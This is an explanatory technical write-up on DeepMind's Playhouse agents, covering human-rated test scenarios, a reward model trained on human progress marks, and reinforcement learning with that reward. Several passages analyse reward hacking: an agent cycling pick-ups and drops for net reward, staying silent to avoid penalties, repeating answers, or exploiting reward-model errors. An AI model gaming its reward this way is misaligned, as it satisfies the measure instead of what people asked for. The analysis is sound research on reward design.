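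### One scenario from selection to score

Suppose a scenario contains a request to touch a candle with a pillow. This resembles the 2020 prompt for setters to ask the solver to touch one object with another. The solver has to recognise both objects, pick up the pillow, carry it to the candle and bring the two into contact.

The team first selects a recorded episode and a point in it where the agent will take over. For each test, the simulator replays the episode up to that point, including the setter's request, so the agent receives the same images and text as the human solver did. The agent then takes control and tries to complete the task.

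If the team runs this ten times from the same starting situation, the continuations differ because the agent draws its actions at random from its policy. In one run, the agent may take the pillow straight to the candle. In another, it may drop the pillow on the way, or walk to the candle and touch it with nothing in its hand.

Raters then watch the recordings. The first attempt clearly succeeds and the last clearly fails, but others require judgment. If the agent picks up the candle and touches the pillow with it, the two objects make contact, but the agent is holding the wrong one. A program that checked only for contact would count this as a success. A person can judge whether it satisfies the request, although two people may disagree.

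If raters accept six of an agent's ten continuations of a scenario, the agent scores 60% on that scenario, and the six successes count towards its overall success rate. The score for a single scenario is imprecise, because ten attempts at a true success rate of 50% give a standard error of 16 percentage points. With 100 continuations, ten for each of ten scenarios, the standard error is at most about 5 points as long as the scenarios stay the same. A difference of 20 points between two agents is then worth investigating, but 5 points could easily be chance.

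When an agent fails, the team can watch what it did and later give a new agent the same request in the same room. Repeating the test is harder after a live session, because the setter may never make the same request again.

### Cost and limits of the STS

The STS should follow the results of live sessions more closely than scripted tasks do, because people make the requests and judge the responses in both the STS and live sessions. It can't be expected to match them perfectly, since live results vary with the setters and what they ask. The judges in both may also make the same mistakes, such as overlooking a certain kind of error, and comparing the two rankings would not reveal those mistakes.

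*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes live sessions as slow and expensive. The Standardised Test Suite (STS) saves work because no live setter has to wait while the agent searches the house.

As in training, a replayed setter can't react, so an agent that sensibly asks "Which candle?" gets no answer. The team can only use interactions it has already recorded. A fixed set also becomes less useful as agents improve, because scenarios that every agent can complete no longer help to rank them. Developers may gradually favour changes that suit these particular scenarios.

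The STS also differs from normal use because the agent takes over from a human solver, so it hasn't dropped any objects or misunderstood anything in the preceding minutes. An agent that handles single requests well but leaves the house in disorder could therefore do better in the STS than in a five-minute live session.

People still have to rate every new set of continuations. This is practical for comparing finished agents, but reinforcement learning needs a reward throughout training, for far more behaviour than people can watch.

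## The 2022 reward model, trained on human marks

To get a reward for reinforcement learning, the team in 2022 had people watch a large sample of recorded episodes and mark the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. The team then trained a network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge the remaining episodes. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training method, which treats each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same episode.

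### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots without the programmed reward. A person watched two clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one, called them equal or said they could not be compared, in which case the researchers discarded the pair.

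To turn these choices into numbers, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden utility $U$ and that only the difference between two utilities affects the choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{U(A)}}{e^{U(A)} + e^{U(B)}} = \sigma\big(U(A) - U(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a person prefers A to B. It is 50% if their utilities are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, and 88% if A's is higher by 2. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

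A network estimates the utilities, and training minimises $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gave to the person's choice. If the network gave A a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the 2017 method, a clip's utility is the sum of the rewards that the network predicts for each of its steps. The researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

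Comparisons do not fully determine the utilities, because adding 5 to every utility changes none of the probabilities. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper in which raters also give reasons for their choices, notes that comparing clips does not determine a unique reward for each step, because any moment in the better clip could be what made it better.

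The method needed little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with human raters required between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues also used about an hour of feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

### Why the team compared moments

In the 2017 experiments, both clips showed an agent attempting the same task. Two episodes in the Playhouse usually have different rooms, conversations and requests. Suppose one solver lifts the right duck but miscounts the chairs, and another builds half a tower and then answers a question about a lamp. A rater would have little basis for choosing the better episode.

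Developers of language models can avoid this problem by giving a model the same prompt twice and comparing the two answers. The team considered an equivalent method, in which two episodes start from the same situation and the human repeats the interaction. They objected that starting conditions are hard to control in many settings, such as robotics, and that long interactions diverge even if they begin identically.

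The first objection is weaker in a simulator. Setter replay already rebuilt rooms and repeated human requests exactly, and the Standardised Test Suite produced several attempts at the same request, which raters could have compared in pairs. The paper reports no such experiment, so we don't know whether marks work better than comparisons would have in the Playhouse. However, marks could also be used where nobody can reset the scene.

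Each mark provides a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of one episode, with the same room and the same request. When the solver picks up the tissue roll that the setter asked for, a rater adds a positive mark, which counts in training as a judgment that the situation after the mark is better than the one before it. The team calls these judgments inter-temporal, a term from economics for choices between outcomes at different times.

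DeepMind researchers had already used comparisons within an episode to train real robots. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues had people draw a curve of the robot's progress while watching a recording. Annotators largely agreed on which of two moments in an episode was better, but often used different overall scales. The researchers therefore trained their reward model on the order of the moments, and counted a pair only if the curve's height at the two moments differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

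The Playroom team had tried drawn curves in 2020 and found them slow and inconsistent. One likely reason for the difference is that Cabi and colleagues asked about one known task at a time, such as stacking a green object on a red one, whereas Playroom raters had to work out a new scale of progress for each improvised request.

### Marks compared with direct scores

Marks also resemble an older form of feedback, in which a trainer watches a single agent and signals approval or disapproval. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a well-known version called TAMER. A model learns to predict the trainer's signal for each action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted signal.

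A TAMER agent treats the trainer's signal as a direct label of how good an action was and does not add up future rewards. Knox and Stone argue that this works because an attentive trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects. They also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, which would change the meaning of a signal over time.

The 2022 team describes its method as a bridge between preferences and feedback on single episodes. Raters choose which moments to judge and mark them only as positive or negative, so they don't have to give an action like picking up a duck a numerical score. The training method treats each mark as a preference between what came before and what came after.

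Marking recordings also avoids a practical difficulty with live signals. A trainer always reacts a little late, so the algorithm has to estimate which action the signal refers to. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, report that a small change in the assumed delay can strongly affect the result. The Playhouse agents acted 30 times a second, too quickly for anyone to label single actions live. A rater with a recording can go back and click on the moment when the solver grabbed the duck. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also note that people give less feedback as they tire, and recordings do not remove that problem.

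### Three kinds of episodes

The team collected marks on three kinds of recordings:

- **Human-human episodes**, in which one person sets tasks for another. These mostly contain long stretches of good behaviour.
- **Human-agent episodes**, in which a person sets tasks for an agent trained by imitation. Setters either chose freely or followed one of 25 prompts, most of them similar to those of 2020.
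- **Shared-control episodes**, in which a person sets tasks for the agent and a second person, the co-pilot, watches through the agent's eyes. When the agent clearly fails, the co-pilot takes over its robot, completes the task and hands control back.

A reward model trained only on human-human episodes would have few examples of the mistakes that agents make. Shared control provides both the mistake and its correction in the same room. For example, an agent may pick up a red fruit when the setter asked for a yellow one, and the co-pilot may then put it down and fetch the right one. Raters can mark the first action as a regression and the later ones as progress, which gives the reward model closely matched examples of each.

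During a takeover, the simulator ignores the agent's choices. The agent's network still processes the episode, and the software gives it the co-pilot's actions as if they were its own previous actions, so its memory matches what the robot has just done. The recording also stores who was in control at each step, which the team used to find difficult scenarios for the Standardised Test Suite, since a takeover shows that a person thought the agent was failing.

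### How raters placed their marks

Raters watched the video from the solver's point of view, with the conversation beside it. They moved through the recording by sliding the mouse left or right, and clicked to add a positive or negative mark.

A positive mark meant that the solver had completed the instruction or come closer to completing it. A negative mark meant that it had made a clear mistake or done something irrelevant. The team illustrated these rules with the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom":

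| Positive | Negative |
|---|---|
| Picks up the orange duck | Picks up a different object |
| Moves into the bedroom | Wanders into another room |
| Puts the duck on the shelf | Puts the duck somewhere else |
| | Knocks over other objects |
| | Says something unrelated |

For conversations, raters marked each of the solver's utterances as positive if it was correct and relevant, and as negative otherwise. Useful questions also earned a positive mark, such as "The white or the red one?" when the setter asked for "the ball" and there were two. The 2020 raters had counted only the solver's first spoken answer.

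The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per five-minute episode. Each episode had roughly four requests, so raters left three or four marks per request. These marks show whether the solver found the duck and where it went wrong, while a yes/no verdict would have shown only whether it put the duck on the shelf.

Most episodes had one rater, and the average was 1.2. This let the team cover more episodes, but most had no second rater whose marks might reveal a careless click. The reward model had to average out such errors over many similar episodes.

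### The training loss, case by case

The IBT model assigns a utility to the solver's situation at each moment. It computes this number from all the images and text so far, because a single image might not show what the setter asked for or what the solver has already done.

During training, the algorithm takes every pair of moments in a recording. Let $u_1$ be the utility at the earlier moment and $u_2$ the utility at the later one. The paper's appendix gives pseudocode with the following cases:

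- **Only positive marks between the moments.** The loss is $-\ln\sigma(u_2-u_1)$, which is small if the later utility is higher.
- **Only negative marks.** The loss is $-\ln\sigma(u_1-u_2)$, which is small if the later utility is lower.
- **No marks.** The loss is $C\,(u_2-u_1)^2$, which is zero if the utility has not changed. The constant $C$ sets the importance of this case.
- **Both positive and negative marks.** The algorithm ignores the pair.

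The first two are the Bradley-Terry loss with the two moments as options. Suppose the utility is 0.2 before the solver picks up the tissue roll and 1.0 afterwards. With a positive mark in between, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(1.0-0.2) = -\ln 0.690 = 0.371.$$

If the rater had added a negative mark, perhaps because the setter wanted a different roll, the loss would be

$$-\ln\sigma(0.2-1.0) = -\ln 0.310 = 1.171.$$

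With no mark, it would be $0.64\,C$. In the positive case, training raises the later utility slightly further above the earlier one. In the negative case, training lowers the later utility relative to the earlier one, and the effect is stronger because the model got the order wrong.

One mark affects many pairs. Suppose the solver picks up the roll at 10 seconds, enters the bathroom at 20 seconds and drops the roll on the floor at 30 seconds, and a rater marks these events positive, positive and negative. Four of the moments in this recording already give six pairs:

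| Earlier moment | Later moment | Marks in between | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 15 s | Positive | Raises the later utility relative to the earlier |
| 15 s | 25 s | Positive | Raises the later utility relative to the earlier |
| 5 s | 25 s | Two positive | Raises the later utility relative to the earlier |
| 25 s | 35 s | Negative | Lowers the later utility relative to the earlier |
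| 15 s | 35 s | Positive and negative | Ignores the pair |
| 5 s | 35 s | Two positive and one negative | Ignores the pair |

The formula is the same for two positive marks as for one, so the algorithm doesn't require the utility to rise twice as far, though each step also appears in its own pair.

Ignoring mixed pairs is cautious, because the marks don't show whether a drop cancels the progress before it. In this example, they don't show whether the solver is better off at 35 seconds than at 5 seconds. Most people would probably say it is, because the roll is now in the right room. *Event2Reward* (2026), a later method for real robots, collects the missing information. Its annotators record a regression and whether the robot later returned to its previous level. The researchers turn these labels into comparisons within the recording, much as the IBT model does with marks.

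IBT also handles unmarked stretches differently from earlier practice. A TAMER agent learns nothing when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may not be paying attention. IBT treats an unmarked stretch as containing no clear progress or regression, so it keeps the utility flat. This is useful because the change in utility later served as the agent's reward, and an agent that stands still should receive almost no reward. The 2020 discriminator had given high rewards for waiting. The drawback is that if a rater overlooks a useful step, IBT counts the missing mark as evidence that the step made no difference.

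### An error in the printed equation

The main text of the paper prints a different formula, its Equation 1:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathbf{prefer}(x_{\le t},x_{\le t'})\,\ln\sigma\big(U_\theta(x_{\le t})-U_\theta(x_{\le t'})\big)\big].$$

Here $x_{\le t}$ is everything observed up to time $t$, and $\mathbf{prefer}$ is 1 when the marks favour the moment $t'$ over $t$. For the example pair, with utilities 0.2 and 1.0 and a positive mark, the formula gives $\ln\sigma(-0.8) = -1.171$, while the pseudocode gives 0.371.

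Minimising Equation 1 would still raise the utility of the preferred moment, but the equation has no lower limit, and it pushes the two utilities apart more strongly as the pair becomes better ordered. When the preferred moment's utility is already higher by 5, the pseudocode's loss has a slope of only 0.007, so training barely changes the pair, while Equation 1 has a slope of 0.993 and would keep driving the utilities apart. If Equation 1 is instead a likelihood to maximise, it favours the wrong moment. The equation also has no term for unmarked pairs.

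The signs are probably wrong, since the pseudocode matches both the paper's description of the method and the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The pseudocode is therefore the better source for reproducing the reward model.

### Training the network

The reward model has the same image, text and memory layers as the agent, with an extra head that outputs the utility. The team started from the weights of an agent it had already trained by cloning, so the network could recognise ducks and shelves before it was trained on any marks.

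Training then combined three losses with equal weights: the IBT loss, behavioural cloning on human-human episodes, and the vision-language matching loss. The team found that both additional losses improved the reward model, including cloning, even though the model never has to act. To predict what a competent person would do next, a network needs to represent what the setter asked for and how far the solver has got, and those features also help it judge progress.

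The team also made artificial examples of bad behaviour. For each episode, with a probability of 0.33, it did one of two things:

1. It replaced the setter's instruction with one from another episode in the batch, so that the solver's actions almost never fitted the request.
2. It replaced something the solver had said with an utterance from another episode, so that the conversation usually no longer made sense.

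These examples discourage the model from assigning a higher utility whenever the solver picks up anything. A model trained on human play could score well this way, because people usually pick up the right object. After a swap, though, the solver may pick up a duck when the setter has asked it to count chairs, which makes picking something up an error.

Swapped instructions are less useful for subtle errors, such as a duck on the wrong shelf. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that changing the instruction teaches a model to tell one task from another, while a misplaced object changes only one relation in the scene, not the instruction. The IBT model had to learn about such errors mainly from human marks, and the human-agent and shared-control episodes probably helped most.

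### Checking the model

The team tested whether the model's output, the utility, rose and fell at the right times in episodes it had not trained on. In one episode, a setter asked for a row of yellow fruits. The utility rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and when it placed the fruit on the floor, and fell when the agent grabbed a red one. Raters had marked the first two moments as positive and the third as negative.

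The team also tested the reward model on speech. They took an episode in which the agent had answered a question correctly, replaced the answer with several wrong ones, and ran the model again on the same images. The reward was positive for the correct answer and negative for the wrong ones, with a smaller penalty for plausible wrong answers than for incoherent ones.

This suggests the model compared the answer with the question and the room, since nothing else in the episode had changed. The milder penalty for plausible answers may partly come from the artificial examples, which taught the model that unrelated utterances are bad. But this was a single question, and the team chose the other episodes as illustrations. The paper does not report how often the model agreed with raters over a large set of unseen marks, so most of the evidence for the model comes from the agents trained with it.

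### Predicting the marks directly

The team also tried a more obvious approach, predicting the marks themselves. The autoregressive (AR) reward model replaces the utility head with a classifier that gives the probability of a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark at each time step. "Autoregressive" means each prediction also depends on the marks before it. When an agent trains with this model, the classifier draws one of the three outcomes at random, and the agent receives a reward of 1, −1 or 0.

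Everything else stayed the same, including the additional losses, the starting weights and the artificial examples. The team trained one agent with each reward model and tested the agents on positioning objects and on the Standardised Test Suite. The agent with the AR model did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than the agent with the IBT model.

The paper does not explain the difference. Timing is one possible reason. Two raters may mark the same grab half a second apart, and the AR model has to predict the exact step, whereas the IBT loss changes only for pairs that include a moment from that half second. Marks are also rare, with about 14 among the 1,125 images that MIA would receive in an episode, so nearly 99% of the correct predictions would be "no mark". Finally, drawing the reward at random adds noise, because an agent may do the right thing and get no reward. The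 IBT model always returns the same utility for the same history.

### Equal marks and short-term progress

The team acknowledges that its method treats all marks as equally important. A positive mark for entering the bedroom, which only brings the solver closer to completing the request, counts as much as one for putting the duck on the shelf, which completes it.

Suppose raters always mark a certain event, calling it progress 90% of the time and a mistake 10% of the time. Taken alone, the event has the lowest average loss when the utility rises by $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. The size of this rise depends on how much raters agree about whether the event is progress or a mistake, so if they agree equally about entering the bedroom and about finishing the task, the two events get the same increase.

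Events that are easy to notice also have an advantage. Take two events that raters never mark as negative, and let $q$ be the share of recordings in which they leave the event unmarked. The best increase $d$ minimises

$$(1-q)\,\ln(1+e^{-d}) + q\,C\,d^2.$$

If $C=1$, for example, an event that raters mark nine times out of ten gets an increase of 1.11, while an equally useful event that they mark half the time gets 0.22. The ratio depends on $C$, but the more visible event gets the larger increase for any positive $C$. These are rough estimates because real training involves many overlapping pairs. They still indicate a bias toward more visible events, particularly since the team asked raters to look for conspicuous progress and mistakes.

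The resulting agent could be short-sighted. Suppose the shelf is full, so the solver has to remove a teddy bear before it can put the duck there. The marking rules give picking up a different object as an example of a negative event, and a hurried rater might not realise that moving the bear helps. The team warns that an agent could become less likely to take a step that raters have often marked as a regression, even when the goal requires it.

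People think ahead to some extent when they judge behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites experiments by Knox and colleagues (2022) in which people compared short stretches of behaviour. The participants' preferences depended less on the total reward in each stretch than on regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. A rater who approves of entering the bedroom judges similarly, because the room is valuable only for what the solver can do there. So the marks can contain information about the future, as long as the rater recognises which steps lead to the goal.

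As a remedy, the team suggests collecting judgments over longer stretches of interaction. This would yield fewer judgments for the same amount of video and make it harder to tell which action led to each one.

### Later feedback interfaces

Some later researchers also turned feedback on a single episode into comparisons, but restricted these to even shorter periods. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people who had continuously rated an agent on a scale from −1 to 1 while it played one of three games. Similar behaviour often received very different ratings. Ji and Chen suspected that people's standards had shifted, so they compared only ratings from the same five seconds. Each five-second window contains ten ratings, which give 45 comparisons. A pair counts as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the range.

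When the feedback was good, reward models trained this way worked better than models that predicted the ratings directly, which supports the decision to learn from order instead of raw scores. Combining the models of many raters made the method more reliable. But a five-second window can't show whether an early detour helped a minute later, so the method does even less to correct short-sightedness than marks do.

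*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) kept comparisons between episodes but let people compare whole groups at once. Its interface arranges similar behaviours into a branching chart, from which the user selects two groups of videos and picks the better one. In an evaluation with experts, the interface produced 86.7% more preferences than ordinary pairwise comparison. In simulated tests on robot tasks, the final agents earned 69.34% more reward. These gains depend on having many attempts at the same task, which the improvised requests in the Playhouse do not naturally provide.

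Interfaces for annotating robot recordings come closer to addressing the problem that all marks count equally. *HELP* (2026) has annotators mark moments of progress, stagnation, regression and recovery, and give each a positive or negative value. They can then penalize a dropped object more than a brief hesitation, but they once again have to agree on a scale.

*Grana* (2026) offers some evidence on how difficult that is. Twelve annotators labelled 100 robot recordings, and two reviewers checked each annotation. Reviewers accepted 76% of the annotations when annotators gave numerical progress scores directly, and 90% when annotators divided the task into subtasks and marked periods of poor or regressing behaviour. The second method was also faster, taking 1.5 minutes per minute of video instead of 2.6. The subtasks also let the reward model keep credit for completed stages when something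 goes wrong later, which the IBT algorithm can't do reliably because it ignores mixed pairs.

Dividing a recording into subtasks is easiest when the robot repeats a known task. In the Playhouse, raters would have had to work out new subtasks for every request, even ones nobody had made before. Marking was easier because raters only had to recognise when the solver was getting closer to fulfilling the request.

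## The 2022 agent, trained by reinforcement learning on that model

The reward model could estimate progress on any request, so an agent could practise without a person watching. In 2022 the team trained an agent, called BC+RL, by behavioural cloning (BC) and reinforcement learning (RL) at the same time. In live sessions, people judged 89% of its attempts successful.

### Finding someone to set the tasks

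A solver needs requests to practise on. People could supply them in live sessions, but *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as difficult because most reinforcement learning algorithms need a lot of data and can be unstable. The team could also have collected a vast number of human-agent episodes and trained the agent only on the recordings. In a smaller experiment, the team tried a third option, training another agent to play the setter.

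For its main results the team used setter replay, as in 2020, so the agent practised on recorded human requests.

### The training loop

The BC+RL agent starts with the weights of an agent that the team has already trained by cloning. It has the same network, with 71 million parameters, plus one extra output called the value head. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Some machines run practice episodes with setter replay.
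2. After each observation, the IBT model computes the utility of the episode so far, and the agent receives the change in utility as its reward.
3. Other machines run the agent's network on recordings of people playing with people, for the cloning and vision-language matching losses.
4. A central machine combines 96 practice sequences with 96 recorded ones, each 50 steps long, and updates the agent's weights.
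5. The practice machines load the new weights and continue.

The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t),$$

where $U(x_t)$ is the utility at that step, given all the images and text so far. If the utility is 0.2 before the agent picks up the tissue roll and 1.0 afterwards, picking it up earns 0.8. If the agent then drops the roll and the utility returns to 0.2, it loses 0.8.

The team used a reinforcement learning method called V-trace, which Espeholt and colleagues introduced in 2018 for training on many machines. Each practice machine uses a slightly outdated copy of the agent, so its episodes contain actions that the current agent might not choose. V-trace corrects for this by giving each action the weight

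$$\rho_t = \min\!\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t})}{\mu(a_t \mid o_{\le t})}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\mu$ is the older copy that chose the action, and $\bar\rho$ is an upper limit on the weight. If the older copy had a 20% chance of grabbing the roll and the current policy has a 10% chance, the action has a weight of 0.5. The limit prevents an action that has become much more likely from dominating the update.

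The value head predicts how much reward the agent will collect from the current moment on. If it predicts 0.5 and the agent then collects 0.8, the update makes the agent's recent actions more likely. If the agent collects only 0.3, the update makes them less likely, even though the reward was positive. Without this comparison, training would reinforce everything the agent did in an easy episode, including its mistakes. The update also uses the prediction as an estimate of the rewards that come after the end of a 50-step sequence.

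### What each part of the loss prevents

The total loss has seven parts. The paper explains only some of the weights, so most of the purposes in this table are the usual ones for such terms.

| Part of the loss | Weight | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning of movement | 1 | Drifting away from the way people move |
| Cloning of language | 5 | Losing speech, which is rare in the recordings |
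| Vision-language matching | 1 | Losing the connection between words and images |
| Reinforcement learning of movement | 0.5 | Copying people's movements regardless of success |
| Reinforcement learning of language | 0.1 | Copying people's answers regardless of correctness |
| Value prediction | 1 | Crediting actions for reward that was likely anyway |
| Penalty on when to speak | 0.001 | Speaking much more or less often than the cloned agent |

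The last part penalizes the new policy for moving away from the original cloned policy, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The team found that only the component that controls when the agent speaks needed this penalty.

The paper does not describe what went wrong without the penalty, but the reward could lead an agent to speak too little or too much. A wrong answer lowers the utility and silence leaves it roughly unchanged, so an agent that usually answers wrongly can improve its reward by never answering. Raters also marked every correct utterance as positive, so an agent might learn to repeat correct answers.

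Continued cloning matters because the reward model is unreliable for unfamiliar behaviour. The paper calls such models "local" because their scores are useful only for behaviour close to that of the current policy. An agent that learned from the reward alone could learn a strange way of holding a duck that the reward model had never been trained on but happened to score highly. Cloning makes this less likely because it trains the agent to imitate people, who hardly ever hold ducks that way.

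Cloning still trains the agent to copy people's mistakes, but a good reward model, unlike the 2020 discriminator, does not reward those mistakes.

### What the rewards add up to

The paper describes the goal as increasing utility between the start and end of an episode, but does not work out how discounting affects this goal. The derivations and examples below use the paper's formula and settings but are not from the paper.

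Without discounting, the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t)\big] = U(x_T)-U(x_0),$$

because every utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the agent picks up the roll, drops it and picks it up again, it earns $0.8-0.8+0.8=0.8$, the same as for picking it up once. A fixed reward of 0.8 for every pick-up would pay 1.6 and encourage the agent to keep dropping the roll.

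This protection works only if dropping the roll returns the utility to its old value, which is not guaranteed. The IBT model computes the utility from the whole episode, so the same arrangement of objects can have a different utility the second time. Its training also ignores pairs of moments with both positive and negative marks in between, so it does not directly train the fall after a drop to match the rise after a pick-up. If picking up the roll added 0.8 and dropping it removed only 0.5, the agent would gain 0.3 each time it repeated the cycle. The paper does not report such behaviour.

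Discounting changes the sum. The algorithm multiplies a reward that is $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma=0.96$. Over a long episode, the total from step $t$ on is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big[U(x_{t+k+1})-U(x_{t+k})\big] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}U(x_{t+k}) \;-\; U(x_t).$$

The first term on the right is a weighted average of future utilities, since the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$ add up to one. The nearest moments have the largest weights. The agent therefore learns to raise the utility soon and keep it high, and the utility at the end of the episode barely affects what it does at the beginning.

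With discounting, undoing a step no longer cancels its reward exactly. If the agent picks up the roll and drops it 10 steps later, the loss counts for $0.8\times0.96^{10}=0.53$, which leaves a gain of 0.27 even though nothing in the house has changed. If it keeps alternating between the two every 10 steps, it earns 0.48 in total, which is better than ignoring the roll but worse than the 0.8 it earns by picking the roll up and keeping it. Discounting therefore weakens the protection against pointless activity but doesn't remove it.

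### A horizon of about seven seconds

The weighted average looks ahead by $1/(1-0.96)=25$ steps on average. The paper does not give the length of a step in seconds, but it defines the reward in terms of observations, so a step is probably one observation. The 2021 agent received 3.75 observations a second, according to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*. At that rate, 25 steps last about 7 seconds, and the weight of a future reward falls as follows:

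| Time until the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.86 |
| 5 seconds | 0.47 |
| 10 seconds | 0.22 |
| 20 seconds | 0.05 |
| 39 seconds | 0.003 |

People needed 39 seconds on average to complete an instruction, which is much longer than the agent's horizon, so a reward at the end of a typical task has almost no effect on how the agent starts it. The horizon is still about ten times as long as in 2020, when it was 10 steps at 15 steps a second, or about two-thirds of a second.

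For most requests this is less of a problem than it seems, because the agent also receives rewards along the way. When it has to put a roll in the bathtub, for example, it earns some reward for picking up the roll and more for entering the bathroom.

A short horizon is more harmful when the agent has to make things worse before it can make them better. Take the full shelf from which the solver must remove a teddy bear to make room for a duck. Suppose removing the bear lowers the utility by 0.5, because raters have often marked picking up the wrong object as a mistake, and placing the duck $n$ steps later raises it by 1.5. The whole sequence increases the utility by 1.0, but its discounted value is

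$$1.5\times0.96^{n}-0.5,$$

which is positive only if $n$ is at most 26, or about 7 seconds. If fetching the duck takes 10 seconds, the agent gets a better return from leaving the bear where it is.

The team worried that its agents would be short-sighted because raters tend to judge what is happening at the moment. Discounting future rewards has the same effect. Better marks could solve the problem if they taught the reward model to raise the utility as soon as the bear leaves the shelf. With the existing marks, the agent would need a discount factor closer to 1, which would make each update noisier because it would depend on more distant rewards.

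Discounting also has the benefit of encouraging the agent to work quickly. Each second of delay reduces the value of a reward by about 14%. Without discounting, the agent would earn the same for finishing a task after 10 seconds as after 60.

### Why the reward uses a plain difference

Researchers who reward progress often add a slightly different formula, $\gamma U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t)$, to a separate reward for the task. This is called potential-based reward shaping, and Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it does not change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the added rewards have the same discounted total for every policy from a given starting point, so no policy can gain by returning to the same states repeatedly. *Event2Reward* uses this formula for robots, together with a reward for completing the task.

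The Playhouse had no separate reward for completing a task. If the team had used the shaping formula alone, every policy would have received the same total from a given start, and the agent would have had nothing to learn. The plain difference avoids this. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper about navigation, splits the shaping formula into a plain difference and a small remainder. Rearranging that split gives

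$$U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t) = \big[\gamma U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,U(x_{t+1}).$$

The part in brackets is the shaping formula, so it cannot make one policy better than another. The rest of the reward is 4% of the current utility at every step. The BC+RL agent can learn from the reward which policy is better only because of this small amount.

Two groups working with robots derived similar results but disagreed about whether to reward high utility. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a network to predict how many steps a robot still needed to reach its goal, and rewarded the robot for reducing the predicted number. They think the extra term helps because it draws the robot towards situations that the human demonstrators handled well. On a task of moving blocks around a table, spending 10% more robot time on practice with this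 reward raised success from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard the same term as a flaw because a robot can earn reward by staying in a fairly good position instead of risking the last step. They use the shaping formula and a reward for completion. When they removed the shaping method, average success on three real-robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robot tended to stop in a "good-enough" state.

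Which view applies probably depends on how easily an attempt can go wrong. A failed attempt to insert a part into a tight opening can undo earlier progress, so waiting just in front of the opening may be safer. In the Playhouse, an agent that drops a duck can usually pick it up again. Continued cloning also encourages the agent to finish, because people usually did. The BC+RL agent completed tasks sooner than the cloned agent, so stalling can't have been a common problem.

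### Testing the agent without its reward model

During training, the average reward per episode rose steadily. It was about equally high on episodes the team had kept out of training, so the agent had not simply memorised the rooms and requests. But the reward would also have risen if the agent had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. To rule this out, the team needed tests that did not use the reward model.

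The first was the scripted probe task "Position", in which the agent has to put one object next to another. When further cloning no longer improved the agent's performance, adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. The BC+RL agent also outperformed the cloned agent on the other five probe tasks. The agent had not received the programmed score for any of these tasks during training, so these results are good evidence that the reward model had captured something that counts as success both in people's judgment and under the programmed scoring.

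For the Standardised Test Suite (STS), the team chose 162 scenarios at random from episodes in which setters had been told to challenge the agent. Each agent continued each scenario 10 times, producing 1,620 continuations, and people judged whether each one was successful. The requests include "Hit the vehicle with the animal" and one to arrange three objects in ascending order. A few seem impossible in the Playhouse, such as eating two fruits.

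People rated the BC+RL agent significantly higher than the cloned agent. With 71 million parameters, it also outperformed a cloned agent with 165 million on both the STS and the probe tasks, so reinforcement learning helped more than making the network 2.3 times as large. The gap might be smaller with more recordings, since the team had concluded in 2021 that larger networks would need more data.

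### Live success of 89%

In live sessions, setters gave an average of 3.5 instructions or questions per five-minute episode and reported after each one whether the agent had succeeded. The BC+RL agent succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the cloned agent.

The paper gives this as 93% of the human solvers' success rate in some places and 92% in others. DeepMind's announcement also uses 92%. Rounding could explain the difference, since a ratio close to 92.5% could produce either figure. The human success rate must have been about 96% or 97%.

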